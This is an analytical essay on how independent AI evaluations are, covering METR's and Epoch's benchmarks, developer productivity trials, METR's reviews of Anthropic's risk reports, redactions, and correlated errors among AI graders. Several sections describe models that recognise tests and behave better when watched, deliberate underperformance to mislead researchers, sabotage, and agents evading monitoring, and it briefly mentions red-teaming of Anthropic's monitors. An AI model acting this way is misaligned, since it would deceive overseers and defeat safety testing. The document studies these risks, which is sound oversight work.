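Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, although two of the six had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch therefore got two very different pictures by changing the kind of test. A reader would learn more from Epoch's index and work tasks together than from two organisations' scores on similar coding benchmarks, even if the organisations have different staff and missions, as METR and Epoch do.

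Epoch's result is a reason not to treat a high index score as evidence that a model can replace research staff. It does not show that the index is wrong, because the best available model can still perform worse than an employee, and tasks from one small research group may not represent work at an AI company.

### Evidence that developers keep private

Much of the evidence on AI research is not public. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which included training data, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR then had to remove most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, without revealing the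 contents of what it withheld.

As a result, outsiders cannot tell how much the developers' in-house suites overlap. If Anthropic and OpenAI designed their tests separately, around problems from their own research, their verdicts would be more independent than the public documents suggest. The verdicts would be less independent if the developers copied the format of RE-Bench or bought tasks from the same contractors. The developers could settle this without publishing the tasks, by describing who wrote them, what they cover and how they are scored.

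Like the public suites, the in-house suites are nearing or at saturation. Webull, a trading platform with a news feed, reports that Anthropic's August risk report described its most concrete task-based evaluations as beginning to saturate, which made the company less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. METR described its own suite as nearly saturated in February. AISI reached the limit of its cyber suite with Mythos Preview, which solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

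These three organisations built separate test suites, but all three lost much of their ability to measure the best models within a few months of one another. A saturated test gives the same result for a model just above its limit and one far above it, so all three could miss a large improvement together. The alternatives are staff surveys, internal records and the impressions of people who use the models, and for unreleased models most of that evidence comes from the developer. Errors in METR's tasks cannot affect the poll of Anthropic's staff, but the poll has its own faults, since employees chose whether to respond and gave quick guesses about their own productivity.

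## What different methods have found

Benchmarks measure what an agent can do alone on a prepared task, and polls show what people believe AI does for them. Researchers have also measured how AI affects real work. Some of their results contradicted the benchmarks, though newer models have made part of that evidence outdated.

### Timing developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were fixed before the flip, AI could not make anyone look more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

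Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. This was surprising because the best models of the time could solve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and machine-learning experts and economists had also wrongly predicted cuts, of 38% and 39%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is a reason for caution about polls that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

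Becker and colleagues did not claim the result would hold elsewhere. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers already knew the projects well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues also warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same kind of work.

METR (2026) reported on a second trial in February 2026. It began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks.

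| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

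Suppose all tasks take the same time without AI, and AI saves 60% of the time on three tasks in ten and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 21.5%. If developers keep all the tasks that would benefit most out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only 5%.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back large open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

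*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, but no re-analysis can recover the tasks that developers never submitted.

The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current models. METR believes AI was speeding up developers by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

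METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

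Participants could not choose their tasks, which removes one source of bias. But the pilot used a single task that a computer can score, and it closely resembles one of the seven problems in RE-Bench. The pilot is good evidence that a newer model helps people more than an older one on that kind of work. It does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or whether AI helps people choose what to research.

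### More code and more finished work

Another approach is to count what people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

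Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that code has not become more verbose. Becker and colleagues had measured time instead of code because they did not trust that assumption. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software did not increase as much.

Some surveys ask people about the value of their work instead of counting lines of code. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR doubts that the gain was that large. Polls of Anthropic's staff also rely on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. The developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

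On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks its users had to go back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment to study the effect on their work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, reports that the rate at which developers got changes accepted barely moved. It also reports that five model upgrades in 2026 made no reliable difference, whereas starting to use a coding agent at all made a large one.

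This result and the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Hua's developers fell back on a newer model than the one in the pilot, and two and a half weeks is a short time. They may also have been waiting for colleagues to review their changes, in which case finishing code sooner would not get more of it accepted. An AI company could face a similar bottleneck if its researchers had to wait for computing power, so a speed-up on one task does not necessarily make research faster.

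### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Automatic tests check whether code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves other features intact. METR (2026) compared the two standards by asking four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know which ones AI had written.

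Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke existing code or failed to fix the problem.

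The gap between the maintainers' scores and the automatic ones may be widening, in which case benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as the level. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). When METR looked only at models that had been the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with a gap that is growing, shrinking or constant.

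METR adds that agents had only one attempt, while human developers would normally revise their work after review. Better instructions might also fix many of the faults. The comparison is good evidence that test scores overstated how often agents produced acceptable code on the first attempt, but the newest model it included, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this error and found it in only one of 27 issues, so correcting it would not have closed much of the gap.

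More recent evidence comes from *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. It builds on criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for deciding whether code is fit to merge. Six models scored between 47% and 55% on the previous version. The new version has larger tasks and stricter standards. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the other four fell to between 24% and 29%.

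These percentages combine many criteria, so they are not acceptance rates and cannot be compared directly with METR's. But strong models still score lower under stricter standards. An assessor who had only the older version would also have thought the six models much closer in ability than they appear on the new one.

### Larger projects

*MirrorCode*, the suite from Epoch and METR, tests whether an agent can rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch believes would take a human engineer weeks. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, which the result suggested was, if anything, too low for some kinds of work.

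The original program specifies with unusual precision what the agent must build, and a computer can check the copy against it. Few research projects start with either advantage. The figure of several weeks is also a judgement, not a recorded human time. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay that called for longer tasks, a METR employee wrote that MirrorCode was less representative than hoped and that models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

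The Remote Labor Index gave almost the opposite impression. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version of each. In the first results, published in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

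GPT-5's time horizon was then about 2.3 hours, and the median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours. If the odds of success fall in proportion to task length, as in the earlier worked example, GPT-5 should have succeeded on about 17% of projects of that length. But many of the projects were visual, and METR had found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A horizon that short would imply a success rate below 1%. GPT-5's score fell between the two predictions. The low scores therefore showed that a horizon measured on software does not carry over to other work, but they were not evidence that the software figure was wrong. They are also not a guide to the models of December 2026, which are far stronger.

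OpenAI has tested its agents on tasks from its own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models efficiently.

If OpenAI measured those hours as METR does, by how long the work takes a skilled person, its agents had a time horizon of roughly three hours on this work. Under METR's usual rule, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours. The tasks and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the lower estimate is consistent with Epoch's finding that no model met its standard for employees. The lower estimate is also based on results from a company with a commercial reason to present its agents as capable.

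### New methods from the same team

METR ran or helped with several of these studies. The table shows which weaknesses of its time-horizon suite each study avoids and which remain.

| Study | Who ran it | Weakness it avoids | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer trials | METR | Prepared tasks with automatic scoring | Developers came partly from METR's own networks |
| Maintainers' reviews | METR, using Epoch's agent runs | Automatic scoring | Small, well-described tasks |
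| Fixed-task pilot | METR | Agents working without people | One task with a measurable score |
| MirrorCode | Epoch and METR | Short tasks | Automatic scoring; estimated human times |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Tests that ignore code quality | Software only |
| Remote Labor Index | Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety | Software only; automatic scoring | Agents working without people |
| OpenAI's research tasks | OpenAI | METR's choice of tasks | A developer judging its own agents |

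A new method from the same team removes errors specific to the old method, but the team's assumptions and habits may remain. Two studies by one team using different methods are therefore stronger evidence than two that share a method, but probably weaker than two from separate teams.

METR's findings have pointed in different directions, which gives some reason to think that it does not consistently lean towards showing either rapid progress or none. In 2025 it reported a slowdown that contradicted the experts. It also published a merge study that lowered the standing of a popular benchmark, and then an estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. But METR could still be overlooking the same things every time, such as kinds of research that its staff rarely do.

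The most useful agreement in the table is between studies with little in common, because a flaw specific to METR's suite could not explain it. Models did worse than automatic tests had suggested when maintainers reviewed their code for METR, when their work was judged by freelance clients' standards in the Remote Labor Index, and when they attempted Epoch's own work tasks.

### Joint tests by government institutes

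As another remedy, government institutes have tried testing the same models together. In 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes held its third joint exercise, this time on agents. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues describe in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) how Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili.

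Seah and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the exercise, were more interested in testing methods than in ranking models. The institutes took many of their tasks from public benchmarks and examined how the choice of language, settings and scoring could affect the results. This is useful because an assessor who uses only one language and one set of settings cannot tell how much of a score comes from those choices. A lower score in Kiswahili, for example, might come from a weaker agent, a poor translation or a grader that is less accurate in Kiswahili.

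The effect of settings also depends on the test. The essay on MirrorCode's predecessor suite originally criticized METR for not trying Claude Code and Codex, the developers' own software for running agents. The essay was later corrected, because METR had tried both and found no significant difference from its own scaffold. One reader found that surprising, since results on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, seem to vary a good deal between scaffolds. A check on one suite therefore cannot show that settings are harmless on another.

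According to Adan and colleagues, the leading institutes in the joint exercise also ran the models, so other participants mostly depended on their runs and would have shared any fault in the agents' setup. The exercise therefore did not produce nine or ten independent verdicts.

### Models that recognise tests

Changing the tasks does not help if a model recognises each new set as a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it then behaved differently. But METR had written in early 2026 that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better.

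This matters most for claims about how a model will behave. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, assessors will see the shortcut in 0.4% of them. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will take the shortcut in 9.5% of those, about 24 times as often. Ten assessors with ten separate suites would all report about 0.4%, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm that figure.

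Measurements of ability are less affected when a model recognises a test, because a model that tries its best will still get an accurate score. The error arises only if the model deliberately underperforms. METR considers this possible for capable models and has improved the automated monitors it uses to detect it.

Studies of ordinary work are a partial check. A model helping a developer with a real bug has less reason to suspect it is being tested than one solving a puzzle in an empty folder, so a large difference between results in the two settings would be a warning. But these studies mostly measure speed and quality, and would seldom catch rare sabotage. METR is exploring very realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect from a model's reasoning or internal activity that the model is thinking about being tested. It has also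 suggested that companies could investigate worrying behaviour in real use, which would provide the most direct evidence, but only after the behaviour had occurred.

### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Assessors increasingly use AI models to read transcripts, look for cheating and mark work that has no single right answer. Using several models from different companies may not provide independent opinions, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.

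Models from the same company or with the same design tended to make the same errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. An assessor who replaces a weak grader with a strong one may therefore get fewer mistakes but share more of them with other assessors.

Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models improved. Both papers cover older models, so their exact figures may no longer hold, but the trend they describe is a reason to expect the problem to persist.

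Suppose two AI graders each miss 10% of the runs in which an agent cheated. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of those runs will get past both graders. If the second grader misses half of the runs that the first one misses, 5% will get past both, and a third similar grader may add very little. People who check only the runs on which the graders disagree would not find these cases. They would need to check a random sample of the runs that every grader passed.

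This matters more as tasks become longer. A reply to the essay on METR's benchmark mentions using AI judges to estimate how long a task would take a person, which would avoid paying to time people for days. But if several assessors used similar judges, the judges' errors about difficulty would affect all of their time-horizon estimates. AI graders also seem weakest where they would be most useful, since the models in METR's November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

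Human graders also make many mistakes. When maintainers reviewed code for METR, they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted. Some of these rejections reflect personal taste, which tends to cancel out when several maintainers review the same work. Errors are less likely to cancel out among AI graders trained on much the same text.

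## Outside reviews of developers' own reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR read largely the same evidence as Anthropic, though it sometimes also had its own.

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of unaided work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company also considered nine ways sabotage could begin, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

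Anthropic gave METR material that the public did not see: the unredacted report, a critique by the company's own stress-testing team, sample data from alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a higher autonomy threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist to confirm the assumptions that METR expected to matter most, though METR could not publish the answers. METR also drew on its own time-horizon measurements of Claude models, which it had not made for this review.

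METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do significant misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where the tests would reveal it. METR thought this unlikely, but the possibility slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion. It also disputed Anthropic's view that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since such a model could do so to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

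Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, some of them new. The exchange improved the report, but METR's final agreement therefore applies to an argument it had helped repair. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not be robust against a developer who tried to game the review.

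### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports, and recommending that readers use the review of the original. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded.

The March review covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR again received an unredacted report and other materials, and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that they could have missed more.

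METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not depend on Anthropic's tests, so it could have exposed some of their flaws. But public use would be a poor way to detect rare sabotage inside the company, where the model does different work and has different opportunities.

METR's May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

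METR objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation. AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all the work. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, and its next risk report discussed how much AI was already accelerating the company.

METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk in May, but METR relied partly on its own reasons. A reader who looked only at their conclusions would have missed both the weakness of Anthropic's argument and the separate support for its conclusion.

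### Anthropic's staff surveys

The February report depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's updated review. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

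The miscount barely changed the strength of the evidence. If 16 randomly chosen employees all answered "no" to a question, up to 17% of the whole staff could still answer "yes", at 95% confidence. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. The mistake is the kind a second reader can catch, because finding it required only the survey's results and some care.

The more serious problem is that colleagues may all misjudge a model in the same way, which a larger sample would not have solved. They use the same tools, hear the same success stories and answer the same badly framed question. If the errors in their answers were correlated at 0.2, the 16 employees would provide as much information as 4 independent respondents, and 130 employees would provide only as much as 4.9. METR recommended a bigger sample, but its recommendations to change the framing and offer finer answer options could do more to reduce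 this shared error.

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much faster AI makes them.

| Survey | Who answered | Reported speed-up of their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026's main risk reports | Heavy users of the model | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 staff, in an informal poll | About 4 times |
| Strongest internal model, October 2026 | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | About 12 times on average |

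The earliest figures appear in *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where the discussion includes doubts that the true effect was so large. The October figure comes from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which reports that METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The polls support the claim that staff find newer models more useful, but they don't reliably measure the size of the change. The rise from 4 to 12 would show that AI had become about three times as helpful if staff always exaggerated by the same factor. But different people answered each time, in different formats, and enthusiasm for new models may have grown. METR had also seen these polls, so its assessment may not be independent of the figure of 12.

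### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR did much more than review a report when it assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied the company's records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff used their free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse the data.

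According to Brinsa, METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, and got more access than it had expected. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic for their scores.

Most of the team thought the pace had probably about doubled, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

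| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is therefore too narrow to reflect all the possible error in the estimate.

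The estimate divides the recent rate of improvement by an earlier rate, so it depends on which earlier period is chosen. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the company's normal rate was 12 points a year, using the normal rate would lower the ratio to about 1.6, with no change in the recent scores. METR recognised that a slow stretch before late 2025 could have exaggerated the acceleration.

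METR needed other evidence to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

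If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate. If the pace had risen to only 1.4 times the earlier rate, the same share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.3 times. Anthropic's threshold does not require AI alone to double the pace, but the interpretation depends heavily on two uncertain estimates, one of which is a judgement by people who had seen the private evidence.

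### What the private risk report added

Alongside this assessment, METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report. It accepted that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold.

The public version of the August report put the speed-up below a factor of 2. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa describes. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

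In this case, a reviewer with private access told the public something it could not have worked out for itself. For nearly three months, the public statement had concealed how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. Correcting it required someone outside the company to read the private version and be free to describe how it differed, but no new measurements, because the relevant uncertainty was already in the developer's report.

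METR had less information for other reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment for METR solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the assessment relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but even a rarely used veto can affect what readers learn, since they might never hear of a review that the developer blocked.

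Anthropic had announced broader terms five days earlier. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that evaluators can understand almost as much about Anthropic's systems as the company does. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

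### Redaction

Redactions had been minor in METR's first review. In October 2025, METR saw the report with and without them and judged that they reasonably balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's. Anthropic marked each redaction in the text, and the redactions covered matters such as how the company filtered training data. When METR thought readers needed to know more about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, Anthropic added some of the missing information.

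By November 2026, METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but the withheld material had become central. Cotra notes that the redactions included METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

Anthropic argued that the redacted details could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing them might increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

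METR said that the redacted material had informed its conclusions most. It also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence must be stronger than the public evidence, but evidence can be highly informative and still leave a wide range of possible answers.

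McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but both had access to the same company's evidence. Outside commentators who repeat the estimate add even less independent evidence, because they know the private data only through METR. Cotra made a separate judgement about how to interpret the threshold in Anthropic's policy, but did not separately measure the pace of progress.

The same difficulty arose when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about that model's abilities, quotes Anthropic attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The company had interviewed the people involved, who said that AI models had given no significant help. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but the evidence it was least able to support publicly, though it gave external reviewers more detail. Those reviewers could judge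 whether the account made sense, but if the researchers had underestimated how much AI helped them, Anthropic and its reviewers could have reached the same wrong conclusion.

### How much a review adds to the developer's verdict

A reviewer's agreement and disagreement carry different weight. Suppose, for example, that half of all wrong reports contain a mistake that can be found in the developer's data, and the other half are wrong because the data are incomplete. Suppose also that a reviewer disagrees with 60% of the reports that contain a findable mistake. Reports based on incomplete data look sound, so the reviewer disagrees with only 10% of them, the same proportion as for sound reports.

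The reviewer will then agree with 90% of sound reports and 65% of wrong ones. Agreement is only about 1.4 times as likely if the report is sound as if it is wrong. Disagreement is 3.5 times as likely if the report is wrong as if it is sound, so it should change a reader's confidence in the report much more.

Adding reviewers who read the same data helps only a little. If three of them agree, and their mistakes are independent apart from those caused by the missing data, the likelihood ratio is about 1.8. No number of reviewers can raise it above 2, because half of the wrong reports look exactly like sound ones. If assessors instead make fresh measurements that find 60% of both types of error, one agreeing assessor gives a ratio of about 2.3, and three independent ones who agree give about 11.

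METR's reviews fall between these two cases, because most of them drew on at least some evidence from elsewhere.

| Review or assessment | Main evidence from Anthropic | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, interviews | METR's earlier time horizons |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and other materials | Weeks of public use |
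| May 2026, automated research | Report, staff survey and private materials | METR's evaluations; no public reports of automation |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal risk report | None |
| November 2026, pace of progress | Internal scores and records, interviews | Scores for other developers' models |

In May, the evidence from elsewhere was the reason METR accepted a conclusion that Anthropic had not adequately supported. In November, including other developers' models reduced the estimated acceleration from 1.9 in the main analysis to 1.4. If METR had only repeated Anthropic's calculation, readers would not have learned how sensitive the result was to the choice of models.

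METR's criticism of Anthropic is also good evidence that close contact does not prevent disagreement. METR publicly rejected the February report's argument and questioned how the company had presented its August estimate. Because METR does not always approve, its reviews can help readers tell a sound report from a poor one.

Most of these criticisms, though, concern things METR could find in what Anthropic had shown it, so they give little evidence of how often METR would notice that something was missing. Its tests of internal monitoring are better evidence. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in October. Such exercises can reveal faults that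 the developer does not know about and so could not have reported. But they test only monitoring, so they cannot show whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

Who requests a review also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. A request from the trust would make the review depend less on management's choice of reviewer, but would not by itself produce new data.

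### One reviewer and four companies

METR also published a Frontier Risk Report in May 2026 that covers four AI companies. Reviewing several companies together lets a reviewer compare practices and notice when one developer leaves out something the others provide, but it also makes the reviewer a common source of error. For example, if METR misunderstood how AI agents might evade monitoring, it could make the same mistake about all four companies.

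METR disclosed in that report that the need for good working relationships with the companies had affected the process and some of its judgement calls. An evaluator that makes a demand one company finds unreasonable could lose access to information that would improve its next assessment. The disclosure does not mean that the findings were false or that anyone acted in bad faith.

The pressure probably makes an evaluator more cautious about criticising companies, although the evaluator could also overcorrect to show that it is independent. If this caution lowered METR's estimate of the risk at all four companies, agreement among the four results would not reveal the error. METR's harsh review of Anthropic's February report came out in the same month, so the pressure did not stop METR from criticising a company publicly. To correct for the pressure, readers would need to know which judgement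 calls it had affected and what METR would otherwise have concluded.

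## Shared staff, funders and workplaces

Evaluators also have ties to developers and to one another through their staff, donors and offices. These ties could make assessors' errors correlated even if each used a different test.

### Moves between employers

Three of the technical staff METR now lists came from competing developers. Joe Benton came from Anthropic, where his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, places him on the Alignment Science team. Josh Engels worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to his MATS profile. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, as the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

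People also move between funders, developers and other evaluators. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes joining Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, in 2019 and later leaving for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

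| Person | Earlier employer | Later employer | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | METR | Developer to evaluator |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | METR | Developer to evaluator |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR | Developer to evaluator |
| Joe Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | Funder to developer |
| Page Hedley | OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy | Guidelight | Developer and funder to evaluator |

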